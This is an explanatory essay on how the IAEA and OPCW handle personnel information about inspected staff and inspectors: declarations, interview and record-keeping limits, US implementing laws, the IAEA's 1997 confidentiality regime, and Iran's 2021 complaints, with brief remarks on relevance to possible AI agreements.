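# Confidentiality rules for personnel information in arms control verification, and their use in AI agreements

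## What verification bodies learn about people

Verification lets the members of an arms control treaty check whether the others are keeping to it. A state that joins usually has to file a declaration, a formal statement of the sites, holdings and production that the treaty covers. It then has to admit inspectors, who compare the declaration with what they find. The declarations, the inspections and the body that runs them make up a verification regime.

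While examining materials and equipment, inspectors also learn who works at a plant and what they do. This knowledge and the identities of the inspectors themselves are personnel information, which can endanger the people it describes if the wrong people obtain it. An AI agreement would raise the same problem if it required states to declare who works on their most advanced systems. Two international bodies, one for nuclear material and one for chemical weapons, have dealt with the problem for decades, mostly without treating it as a separate one.

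### What the IAEA and the OPCW check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957 and based in Vienna, applies safeguards, which use declarations, inspections and analysis to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that states without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 agree to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Most of this work is bookkeeping. The state reports what it holds and moves, and inspectors measure, take samples and attach seals. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for these states, the technical result for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period and the accuracy of that figure, with no information about individuals.

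The IAEA also looks for nuclear material and activities that a state has failed to declare. A hidden plant has no declared records to audit, but it leaves traces in purchases, satellite images, scientific papers and the careers of the people who could build it. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report to its governing board, dates the agency's unit for analysing open sources to 1991, when the agency began using all available information to test Iraq's declarations. Much of the IAEA's interest in individuals probably comes from this search for undeclared activities.

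The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using these weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, lists the OPCW's main tasks as checking regular declarations through routine inspections of military and industrial sites, conducting "challenge" inspections when a member state asks for one, and investigating alleged use. Many of the industrial sites are ordinary, privately owned chemical plants, so the staff that inspectors meet there may have nothing to do with weapons.

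### Why a treaty that demands openness also needs secrecy

A government will let foreign officials into its plants only if it trusts them with what they see. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017), which sets detailed rules on protected information, begins with this exchange. States disclose enough to show that they comply, and in return they get credible assurance that the rest stays hidden and that confidential information goes no further than it must. If confidentiality fails, states will start to restrict access.

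Greco (1991) wrote *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. He argued that if parties use their verification rights for anything other than checking compliance, the resulting suspicion will sooner or later undermine the agreement. He reported that the chemical industry feared for its trade secrets and governments for their military secrets, and that officials in Washington were beginning to want a limited right to refuse inspections on request. He did not list the safety of plant staff among these concerns. Greco also saw a drawback to strict secrecy, as the IAEA's confidentiality had by then led to calls for more openness about its findings.

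This history explains why the rules, which were designed to protect trade and military secrets, protect employees' names only incidentally. The OPCW defines "information" so broadly that it covers any knowledge in any form, including what a person picks up by being on a site. A worker's name therefore falls under the same duty of secrecy as a production figure. But the OPCW's examples of its most sensitive category are process flow diagrams, site photographs and customer lists, not staff lists.

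### How names reach an inspectorate

Verification bodies learn about people most obviously through states' declarations. For each nuclear facility, INFCIRC/153 calls for a name and address for routine business, and someone has to answer follow-up questions. Names are a tiny part of what states submit. The IAEA counts about 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports alone, nearly all of them about quantities of material. States also make roughly 2,100 declarations a year under additional protocols, which are supplementary agreements that give the agency wider access. These declarations reveal more about people because they cover research that involves no nuclear material, and the IAEA compares one state's account of a joint project with its partner's. If only a few specialists in a country work on a subject, the institute and project title can be enough to identify them without their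 names.

Inspectors learn more about people on site. The rules for chemical inspections are in Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex, which is available online as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Facility representatives brief the team for up to three hours when it arrives. The inspectors may then interview any of the staff in the presence of representatives of the inspected state, who may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists that it is relevant, the question goes to the state in writing, and the inspectors may note any refusal in their report. At the end, the head of the team signs the preliminary findings and a representative of the state countersigns them, so the findings always include the name of at least one person from the inspected state.

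OPCW inspectors can also learn about people from the plant's own records. They may examine any documents they consider relevant to their mission. They may ask only for what the inspection requires, but those documents can still include names, because working documents often combine information about people and processes. A shift log that shows how much a reactor vessel produced is also likely to show who was operating it. Training files and access lists reveal more, because they connect a named person with a skill or a particular room.

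An inspectorate can learn some names without an inspection. The IAEA searches scientific and technical literature, patent databases, trade publications and company websites, and it subscribes to commercial services such as Web of Science. Papers and patents name their authors, usually with an employer. This information is public, and scientists who publish have chosen to be known, but combining it with other information creates a risk. Anyone can see who wrote a paper on uranium conversion, but the IAEA may be able to connect that person with a declared site, an operating record and an unanswered question about the state's programme.

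The last kind of information comes from other governments. The IAEA calls it third-party information, and it includes what states collect through "national means", a diplomatic phrase that covers intelligence. The agency describes it as a very small but sometimes important share of what it holds, and reports that some of it turned out to lack credibility. An error or a deliberate falsehood in such information could put a person under suspicion. When the IAEA follows up this information, it always approaches the state concerned first. That government may be able to infer from a question about a particular laboratory which of its employees has attracted foreign attention, or which of them might have talked.

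### The inspectors' own names

Verification bodies learn about staff in inspected programmes as a by-product of checking something else. The rules, however, require that governments learn who the inspectors are.

Under the Verification Annex, the OPCW's Secretariat (its permanent staff) had to send every member state the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, along with their qualifications and professional experience, within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. Later additions follow the same procedure. A state accepts any inspector it does not object to within 30 days of acknowledging the list. It need not give a reason for objecting, and an inspector it rejects may not take part in inspections on its territory. A state may also object later to an inspector it had accepted, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it may not use an objection to remove a member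 of that team. The notice includes the inspectors' names, the point of entry, the estimated time of arrival and the site.

The IAEA shares a nuclear inspector's details with the governments that might receive that inspector, whereas more than 190 governments may hold a chemical inspector's name and career history. The IAEA proposes inspectors to one state at a time, and INFCIRC/153 makes each designation depend on that state's consent. *The Agency's Inspectors*, a 1961 IAEA memorandum, already provided for telling the state each candidate's name, nationality and grade and for certifying the candidate's qualifications. East Germany's safeguards agreement, published in the law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), has almost the same list, plus any "other particulars as may be relevant".

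Both practices follow a wider custom. Greco found inspector lists in the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles and in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, each with some right to have individuals struck off. The lists exist because a state that fears spies among the inspectors wants to vet them. Vetting, however, exposes the inspectors' personal information.

In return, inspectors get legal protection. Members of an OPCW team have the personal inviolability of diplomats from their arrival in the inspected state until they leave it, and similar protection in transit. Afterwards, the protection covers only their official acts. Under the Verification Annex, they hold these privileges "for the sake of this Convention" and not for their own benefit.

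### What can happen to a person whose name gets out

Recruitment by intelligence services is the least visible harm. A service that wants to understand a weapons programme first has to find someone worth approaching, and a list of staff by function makes that much easier. Inspectors are also attractive targets because one inspector may have seen inside plants in a dozen countries.

Coercion uses the same knowledge to threaten a person or their family instead of making an offer. The threat can also come from the person's own government. An engineer who answers an inspector candidly does so in front of that government's officials, and it can punish the engineer afterwards. Inspectors face pressure too. In 2019, Iran temporarily prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country after alleging that she had set off an explosives detector at the Natanz enrichment plant.

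Governments openly harm individuals through sanctions. UN Security Council Resolution 1737 of 2006 froze the assets of named Iranians and identified them by post, including managers of work at Natanz. Such a list requires names and job titles. Whether sanctions on a weapons official are an injury or a proper consequence depends on one's view of the programme, but sanctions on a junior employee who had no say in it are hard to defend.

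The most serious harm is assassination. Several Iranian nuclear scientists have been killed this way, and it is disputed whether IAEA information helped to identify any of them. Such disputes are hard to settle because the same name may appear in a journal, a conference programme and an intelligence file, so neither the person harmed nor the inspectorate can usually prove whether the inspectorate was the source.

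### Confidentiality belongs to the state

Despite these dangers, both regimes give the state, rather than the person named, a say over what happens to the information.

Under the OPCW's policy, information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it so. That state chooses the level of protection. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, can also decide to treat information as confidential if disclosure could damage the state or the working of the Convention. Harm to "any national of a State Party" is one factor the Director-General weighs against others, such as the needs of verification and the benefit of publicity. Confidential information that refers to a state may be released with that state's consent, without further consultation. A government could therefore consent to the disclosure of its scientists' names without anyone having to ask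 the scientists.

The IAEA's arrangement has much the same effect, though the state's control is less direct. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may not pass on anything it learns through safeguards, whether or not the state has labelled it confidential, except for specific information that its board or safeguards staff need for their duties. The state has a say on particular points. For example, it can ask that especially sensitive design information stay on its premises, and the IAEA needs the agreement of the states concerned before it publishes even summaries about their nuclear material. The broad ban on disclosure benefits plant workers, but they cannot enforce it, because only the state and the agency can bring claims under the agreement or take a dispute to arbitration.

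The gap in protection for individuals is clearest in the OPCW's breach procedures. The Director-General must investigate when a state alleges a breach, and must also act on other sufficient evidence, including evidence of a clear risk of disclosure that could harm a state's national. An injured person could therefore write to the Director-General, who would have to act only if the evidence was sufficient. A state that is dissatisfied with the outcome of an investigation it requested can ask for the Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW's panel for such disputes. The Director-General can do the same if an investigation stalls, the conference of member states can refer a dispute to the panel, and two states can choose it to settle a dispute between them. The procedures give the injured person no right to ask for the panel. An employee suspected of the leak has more rights than the person it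 harmed, including written notice of any interim measures, an appeal against punishment, and a statement of exoneration if the charge fails. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also expressly protects inspectors, as Secretariat staff, from the public release of information that touches on their privacy, but not from the circulation of their names to governments.

The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which drafted the rules before the Convention took effect, had a working group whose tasks included discussing any further proposals on compensation for losses from breaches of confidentiality. The group recorded that it had received none. The policy now leaves compensation to the law of each member state, which is little help to someone whose own government disclosed their name.

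## Limits on what inspectors may ask, record and take away

Neither regime offers a person much remedy after a leak, so the surest protection is for the inspectorate never to hold the person's name. Both regimes restrict what inspectors may demand and allow some papers to stay in the inspected state. These restrictions cover all kinds of information, so they keep a name out of the inspectorate's files only when inspectors can do their job without it.

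### The minimum-information rule in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets the agency require "only the minimum amount of information and data" that its responsibilities call for. For each facility, that is only what the agency needs to safeguard the nuclear material there. Iran's version of these provisions appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter in which the Iranian ambassador complained that the agency was failing to protect confidential information. The IAEA's earlier safeguards system of 1965, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), had almost the same words but applied them only to the agency's review of a plant's design.

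How much the rule protects depends on what the agency has to find out. An inspector checking a plant's uranium balance has little use for the operators' names, but an analyst looking for a hidden laboratory may have good reason to ask who works with whom. The Iranian letter cites the rule as evidence that the agency's work should be non-intrusive. By contrast, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which advise states on their additional protocols, stress the need for a picture full enough to show that a declared programme conceals nothing. The rule's wording supports both readings, because it limits the agency to the minimum its responsibilities require, and that minimum rises when those responsibilities grow.

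The rule also applies only to what the agency may require of a state. It does not restrict what inspectors notice and write down, or what analysts find in scientific journals.

### Papers that stay in the inspected state

A state that asks to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises need not send it to the IAEA in Vienna, but must keep it readily available for further examination.

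The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, sets out the American procedure in its rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. A company that does not want a document sent to the IAEA in Vienna must identify the document or passage and give its full reasons. The NRC weighs the company's concerns, including its competitive position, against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document. The company must invoke this rule expressly, even if it has already asked the NRC to withhold the document from the American public.

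The safeguards agreement offers this option only for design information, so a personnel file would not qualify on its own. An organisation chart bound into a set of plant drawings would stay behind, but only because the drawings do. The NRC rule is wider. It covers any particularly sensitive information that a company customarily holds in confidence, which could include a staff list. Under both rules, inspectors still read the document and can learn what it says, even though they cannot copy it.

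The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar option in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility may stay locked up there, and the government office that deals with the OPCW may store other data. The agreement for each facility sets out the details of on-site storage. Inspectors must also remove only as much confidential information as their work requires.

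The inspected state can check what inspectors take away. Under the Verification Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the team gives the state a list of the samples, copied documents and other material it is removing. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, and the state may request copies of the data the Secretariat has gathered about its facilities. A government that wants to protect its chemists can therefore find out whether their names are in the papers taken away. The chemists themselves have no right to check, and their government can also use the copies to see what the inspectors recorded about them.

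### Managed access and "the rights of individuals"

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wider access, but Article 7 lets a state control how the agency uses it by requesting managed access. A state can do this to stop the spread of information that would help someone build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. For example, the state might cover a piece of equipment or agree a route through a building.

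Under the IAEA guidelines, states should say in their declarations where they expect to need such controls. The agency then assesses whether the state's proposal would let inspectors establish what the agency wants to know about that location. The controls must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared material or activity.

None of the three purposes of managed access is to protect people. A state could still use it that way by classing a guard roster as physical protection information, or by removing a staff list from an office wall as commercially sensitive. Whether a name stayed hidden would then depend on how well it fitted a category meant for something else.

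The Protocol does mention individuals in its preamble, under which the agency must take into account the need to respect health, safety and security provisions and "the rights of individuals" when it applies safeguards. A preamble helps to interpret a treaty's articles but seldom creates a duty of its own, and this one does not specify which rights it covers. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, discuss the paragraph under constitutional and legal limitations, next to the limits on what states must report about private research and on where inspectors may go. This placement suggests that the negotiators were thinking more of protections such as those against unreasonable searches than of the danger that an agency file might expose a scientist. A state could still cite the phrase when it objects to a request for someone's personnel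 file.

The Protocol's declaration forms also affect what the IAEA learns about people. Under the IAEA guidelines, every declaration has the same heading: the state, its safeguards agreement, the relevant article, a serial number, the date of preparation and the period covered. The heading has no field for a person. The format of the entries below it depends on the article. For research that involves no nuclear material, the Protocol itself requires a general description and a location, which can identify a lone specialist. The guidelines also invite explanatory notes, in which an official could volunteer a name. The agency may ask the state to amplify or clarify any entry.

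### What chemical inspectors may write down

Under the Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may request only the information they need to fulfil their mandate. They may not record information they pick up incidentally that is unrelated to verifying compliance. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the Annex binds states as fully as the treaty's main articles.

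Both conditions must hold before the ban applies. When an inspector copies a shift log to check how long a reactor ran, the operator's name is probably incidental, and a careful inspector would black it out. An inspector who wanted to question that operator about the entry could reasonably call the name relevant and keep it. The ban also does not cover what inspectors remember. If an inspector reads a name without recording it, only the duty of secrecy, which continues after the inspector leaves the Secretariat, prevents its disclosure.

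Further limits apply after the inspection. The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The Secretariat must, if necessary, put these facts into a less sensitive form before sharing them outside the Secretariat and the inspected state. It must also store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows. An employee's name undermines that precaution, because anyone who can look up where the employee works can identify the facility. Removing names is therefore a sensible way to protect the facility, and it incidentally protects the employee too.

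### Interviews

Rules on paperwork cannot keep an inspector from meeting employees face to face in interviews. State officials sit in on chemical inspectors' interviews and can object to questions to protect the state's secrets, but their presence leaves the employee no privacy from the government. Interview procedures can vary from plant to plant. The American model agreement for inspected facilities, printed with the regulation *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention*, has an attachment for agreed interview procedures.

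In the United States, the chemical weapons law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to accompany every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The agent may therefore hear a chemist's answers to an inspector's questions. The law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining the inspection, presumably so that companies need not fear that a treaty inspection will turn into a regulatory one.

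Inspectors have wider interview rights when they investigate an alleged chemical attack. Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a South African copy of the relevant part of the Verification Annex, allows them to interview and examine people who may have been affected, and to interview eyewitnesses and the medical staff who treated victims. Inspectors need more personnel information here than in a routine inspection, because they have to be able to find a witness again and judge whether the account is reliable. The witnesses may also have more to fear from exposure, especially if those who used the weapon still control the area.

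### American laws that exclude personnel data

Both U.S. laws that implement these regimes expressly exclude personnel data from inspections unless the international agreement requires its inclusion. The chemical weapons law of 1998 lets inspections cover all records, files and other things on the premises that relate to compliance, but lists what they may not cover "unless required by the Convention". The list includes financial, pricing, research and patent data, "personnel data", and data that a company keeps to comply with environmental or occupational health rules. It also includes people entering or leaving the site, so inspectors may not use an ordinary visit to log who comes and goes. The 2006 law on the Additional Protocol has the same list without the item on people entering or leaving, and makes an exception for anything "required by the Additional Protocol".

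The exceptions remove much of the protection that the exclusions provide. The Convention entitles inspectors to see the records they consider relevant, so a team that needs a training file to settle a question about compliance can argue that the Convention requires it. The section on inspections also does not define personnel data, and a shift log could count as a production record or a staff record. In practice, the exclusion probably works as a presumption that gives the company a ground for refusing a personnel file and requires the inspectors to explain why they need it.

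Commercial concerns explain why personnel data appears beside the other items on these lists. In the U.S. Code, the chemical weapons law defines confidential business information as privileged and confidential trade secrets or commercial or financial information, plus everything on the list of exclusions, including personnel data. This is broader than the term's usual meaning. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), which advised governments on their own chemical weapons laws, gave formulas, processes, price codes and customer lists as examples of confidential business information and did not mention staff records.

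Both laws require the government to send the plant's owner or operator a notice with the inspectors' names and titles. If officials cannot deliver the notice, they may post it prominently at the site.

The 2006 U.S. law bars the government from declaring Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance to the IAEA, or letting the agency inspect them under the Protocol. It also bars the government from giving the agency classified information. These restrictions protect the Americans at greatest risk, those who work on nuclear weapons, more strongly than any rule about names. The United States could reserve this exclusion because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. States that have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material cannot protect their scientists in this way.

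### Penalties for disclosure

Under the U.S. Code, a current or former federal employee who wilfully discloses confidential business information from the chemical weapons regime, knowing that the law forbids it, faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The offender may also forfeit property. The definition of this information includes personnel data, so leaking a chemist's name from an inspection file could be an offence, though a defendant might argue that a bare name is not commercial information. The same provisions apply to employees of the OPCW's Secretariat, but a prosecutor would probably first need the Director-General to waive the employee's immunity.

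The law allows disclosure to the OPCW and other member states as the Convention provides, to congressional committees with jurisdiction, and for law enforcement. The government must also disclose information when it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It normally has to notify the person who supplied the information or, if it came from another source, the person it concerns. It must then wait 30 days before disclosure and hold a hearing if that person objects. The government can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement, and it can overrule the objection. Even so, the law gives the person concerned a chance to object, which neither treaty does.

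Under the same law, people injured by wrongful acts of American officials or OPCW staff can sue the United States for damages, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. The law then directs the government to recover its money. The government must impose sanctions for at least ten years on an OPCW employee whose actions made it liable, and for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged that employee to disclose confidential business information. The president can waive the sanctions against a foreign government. A former OPCW employee and the employee's spouse and minor children can also lose the right to enter the United States, but only if the disclosure caused an American financial loss or damages for which the United States was held liable.

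The 2006 law on the Additional Protocol does much less to deter leaks than the law on chemical inspections, because it does not create a specific criminal offence for them. Other federal laws may still punish an official who leaks. The 2006 law's subchapter on confidentiality is a single sentence that exempts everything the government acquires under the Protocol from public records requests. This exemption covers more information than the equivalent rule for chemical inspections, but it carries no penalty. The law's civil fines, of up to $25,000 per violation, apply to people who obstruct access or fail to keep and submit records.

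### The cost of not keeping names

Suppose that OPCW inspectors meet a specialist in corrosive gases at a declared chemical plant. Two years later, a different team meets her at a pesticide factory that the state says is unconnected to the plant. Her presence at both sites may mean that they belong to the same programme. To show the connection, the OPCW would have to compare records from both visits, but the Confidentiality Annex makes it unlikely that a record of her from the first visit exists.

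Her presence at the first plant is unremarkable. The inspectors have no compliance reason to write down her name, so the ban on incidental records applies. Her name becomes relevant only when it turns up again, and by then there is no earlier record to compare it with. Even if the first team did need a document that named her, it may be in a locked cabinet at the first plant, and a copy at headquarters may be in a form that hides which plant it came from. The second team may then have to rely on the memory of inspectors who are not on it, and a government could easily dismiss their recollection.

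This drawback seems acceptable for routine chemical inspections, because a team can check declared quantities of chemicals without knowing who made them. A shared specialist is also weak evidence, since consultants and contractors visit many plants, engineers change jobs, and two people can have the same name, especially after transliteration into another alphabet. A file of every name would produce many false leads, each putting a real person under suspicion.

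The loss would be greater in a search for undeclared nuclear work, where a link between people may be the first clue. The IAEA has more freedom here, since its minimum-information rule lets it seek names it needs for such a search, and it can find many more in scientific publications. It can also match records about equipment without naming anyone who ordered or installed the item. Under the IAEA guidelines, each entry in a declaration has a unique reference number, which the agency can use, for example, when it asks an importing state to confirm an export that another state has declared.

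A similar method for people would need an identifier that stayed the same from site to site. That identifier would itself be personnel information, because anyone who learned whose it was could trace that person through the files. A sealed list of names might allow the comparison without giving inspectors the names in advance. Without a method like these, the second team can only ask the specialist, in front of her government's officials, where she worked before.

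## How the IAEA protects safeguards information

Some names will reach the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, however strict the limits on inspectors are. The safety of the people named then depends partly on how the IAEA handles its files.

A state might declare a small research project on uranium conversion, and specialists everywhere might know which chemist runs it. The IAEA's rules protect the declaration as information about the state, not as personal information about the chemist.

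### The legal duties

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. It also bars them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, as the IAEA reminded its Board of Governors in 2014. The ban on outside instructions matters because inspectors are citizens of states whose intelligence services might ask them for help.

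In safeguards agreements, the agency also promises each state that it will protect confidential information. Under the 1965 safeguards system, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, staff could share such information only with the Director General and colleagues the Director General had authorised. The Board, the 35 member states that oversee the agency's work, could publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without the consent of the states concerned. INFCIRC/153 later required that consent. Both texts let the agency give the Board specific information about a state, and this is the main way detailed information leaves the Secretariat.

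Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles and measures for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and periodically review it. Article 15 covers all confidential information the agency learns, including under the older agreements.

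The first draft of the Model Additional Protocol had no article on confidentiality. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how one developed in 1996 and early 1997, when governments realised how much more they would have to declare. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. Spain wanted the text to set out the agency's responsibility if information leaked. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea suggested that an independent commission of a few states monitor the regime.

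The Protocol includes none of the last three ideas. The Secretariat argued that protective measures would need constant updating, so the treaty should state a clear duty and leave out the details. That is a good reason to leave out rules on locks and computer networks, but a less convincing one for leaving out the consequences of a leak, which the negotiators also left to the Secretariat and the Board. Germany did win a smaller change. An earlier draft had put breach procedures under the conditions of staff employment. Germany objected that a breach was not only a staff matter, so the final text lists the procedures separately.

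### The 1997 regime and its labels

The details are in two Board papers from 1997. The Board generally endorsed the first, GOV/2897, in March and asked for a supplement. A group of experts under an Australian chairman discussed a draft of the supplement on 6 November, and the Secretariat issued it as GOV/2959 on 14 November. The Board then adopted it. Progress papers followed in 1998, 1999 and 2002.

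These are internal Board papers, so outsiders know of them mainly through other works. Rosenthal and colleagues give their dates and titles, and the IAEA has described the regime briefly in later reports. A letter from Iran's ambassador, which the IAEA circulated in February 2021, gives more of their content, but Iran had a complaint to press.

According to that letter, a state may ask the IAEA to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not then declassify it without the state's consent. The wording suggests that the Secretariat applies the label and the state can only request it, whereas an OPCW member designates its own information as confidential.

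As with the OPCW's rule on consent, the veto belongs to the chemist's government and not to her.

An outsider also cannot easily tell how strongly the IAEA would protect a document about her, such as a staff list. Besides "safeguards confidential" documents, the agency has mentioned rooms for "highly confidential" information and a computer system for "higher classification levels", but these descriptions do not list all the levels or give the test for each.

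### From arrival to analysis

The chemist's government would probably submit the entry about her project through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the agency launched in 2017. By the end of June 2025, 127 states and two regional bodies had joined it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states. They use the portal to submit accounting reports, declarations under additional protocols and design information, and the agency uses it to send requests and acknowledgements. The portal keeps a log of these exchanges to preserve institutional memory. If the agency asks about the chemist's project, the question and her government's answer may therefore stay on file long after the project ends.

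The IAEA's Department of Safeguards keeps its information separate from that of the rest of the agency. In 2014, the IAEA told its Board that the department had its own computer network, logged all activity on it and encrypted laptops and memory sticks. Staff kept classified papers in safes inside secure offices, on floors with controlled entry. The department's experts, the agency's internal oversight office and outside auditors checked these arrangements.

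By 2025, the department kept its more highly classified information on a system that was not connected to the internet. The IAEA also reported that the department had completed a major effort to detect and respond to intrusions on its internet-facing network, because both criminal and targeted attacks were increasing. The department was replacing the system that controls entry to its premises and was due to finish in early 2026. It had also introduced a chatbot for administrative support, which uses a language model that runs offline on its premises.

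Most of these measures are meant to keep outsiders out. The main control on insiders is need to know, which means staff may see safeguards information only if their official safeguards duties require it. Many people can still meet that condition. For each state, a state evaluation group led by an officer responsible for the country analyses everything the department knows about the state. The group's report is then reviewed within the division and goes to the division's director, a departmental committee and its subcommittee, and a section that checks quality. Each year, the department also appoints teams to review the evaluations of selected states again.

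All these readers have an official reason to open the report. If it names the chemist, they will all learn her name, although most only need to know whether her project fits the state's declared programme. The need-to-know rule, as the IAEA describes it, restricts who may open a file but does not address whether the file needs to include a name. Analysts could leave the name in the original source and cite only the declaration's reference number. The agency's public accounts do not show whether they do this.

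Restricting access to information can prevent analysts from seeing links between sites, as can leaving names out of records. The IAEA's security aims include keeping information available for joint analysis, as well as keeping it confidential and protecting it from tampering. The agency therefore cannot protect people simply by reducing the number of readers. A rule about what goes into each document would probably do less damage to the analysis.

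### Duties that outlast the job

Everyone who works for the IAEA signs a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any agency information, and again when they leave. Staff Regulation 1.06, which Iran's letter quotes, requires "the utmost discretion" in all official business. Staff may not pass unpublished information to any person or government unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. They may not use it for private advantage, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it.

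These duties continue after employment ends. According to the letter, departing staff must also affirm that they hold no safeguards documents classified as confidential, which can stop an employee from taking a file home by mistake.

Enforcement is weaker than the duties themselves. The agency can discipline a serving employee but has much less power over one who has left. Rosenthal and colleagues record that in October 1996 Brazil cited the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors as a reason to limit what states would have to tell the agency. The Secretariat had said in July that it was looking at penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany's proposal would have dealt with the problem more directly by making national courts responsible. Without it, prosecuting a former inspector depends on the law of the country concerned, and many countries may have no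 law that applies.

The ban on publication is also hard to apply to experts. A former inspector who writes about centrifuges draws on decades of experience, some of it confidential, and may not always be able to say where a particular piece of knowledge came from. The ban is easier to apply to names, because a former official seldom needs to identify a plant employee to make a technical point and could reasonably be expected to check for a public source before doing so.

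### How detail reaches governments

The exception for the Board applies "only to the extent necessary" for the agency's safeguards responsibilities, but it does not require the consent of the state concerned. This is reasonable because the Board has to judge whether a state is keeping its agreement and cannot do so on the Secretariat's word alone. If consent were required, a state under suspicion could keep the evidence from the Board.

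In practice, the information reaches people well beyond the Board. The Secretariat posts Board documents on GovAtom, a website for member governments. The IAEA stated in 2014 that GovAtom ran on the agency's general network, not the separate network of the Department of Safeguards. A finding from the department's protected files therefore moves to a less protected system when it goes into a Board report. Each government then decides which of its officials and agencies may read the report. The confidentiality duties in the Statute and the staff rules bind the agency's employees but do not bind the diplomats who download it.

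Board documents often carry the label "Restricted Distribution". The agency's 2014 report on safeguards has this label and is also marked "For official use only", yet anyone can read it on Arms Control Law, a public blog. The copy does not show whether somebody leaked it or the agency permitted its release. The report describes general methods and does not discuss individual scientists, so the posting probably harmed nobody.

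Reports on Iran have an even wider official audience. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June, went to the Board and in parallel to the UN Security Council. The Director General also repeats some findings in his opening statements to the Board. In March 2026, he told the Board that Iran was still facilitating access to facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, but had failed to provide other reports and access that its safeguards agreement required (IAEA, 2026). These findings are about facilities rather than people, but if the Secretariat ever named a person in a report, the name would reach the same audience.

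The agency handles its yearly conclusions about all states more cautiously. The Secretariat gives the Board a *Safeguards Implementation Report*, and the public gets a shorter statement with some background. The Board authorised the release of the statement for 2024 in June 2025.

### Iran's thirteen requests

Iran first complained formally about these practices in September 2005, when it wrote that Western media always obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. The letter of February 2021 repeated the complaint at greater length and described leaks and unauthorised access over two decades as a critical problem for Iran's cooperation with the agency. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had violated the confidentiality duty in INFCIRC/153. That does not rule out leaks, because a government can leak a report without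 any violation by the agency.

Much of the letter is about GovAtom. Iran said it had more than 1,000 users from all member states, and that some had left their diplomatic missions but still had active accounts. The total averages only about six accounts per member state, as the agency had roughly 170 members at the time. The old accounts are a more serious problem, if Iran was right about them, because people who have left their missions no longer have a need to know, and closing an account takes little effort.

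Iran also objected to the label "restricted distribution", arguing that reports on its programme contained confidential information throughout and that the agency should mark them as confidential. A stronger label would change very little unless it also brought stricter handling, such as numbered copies or a secure reading room, because 1,000 people could still download the reports.

The letter ended with thirteen requests. Iran asked for urgent meetings with the Secretariat, and for a briefing and a visit so that its officials could see how the agency protected Iran's information. It asked the agency to leave detailed results out of reports and technical briefings, mark every report on Iran "confidential", and publish none without Iran's prior consent. It also asked the agency to remind governments of their duties, investigate leaks, reconsider the use of GovAtom, share information only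 with Board members, and secure the reports it sent to the Security Council.

The remaining requests were about accountability. Iran wanted a procedure for complaints against current and former staff, starting with an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Department of Safeguards whom it accused of repeated breaches. It also asked for regular briefings to member states, a detailed section on confidentiality in the agency's annual reports, and a commission like the OPCW's to monitor confidentiality and settle disputes.

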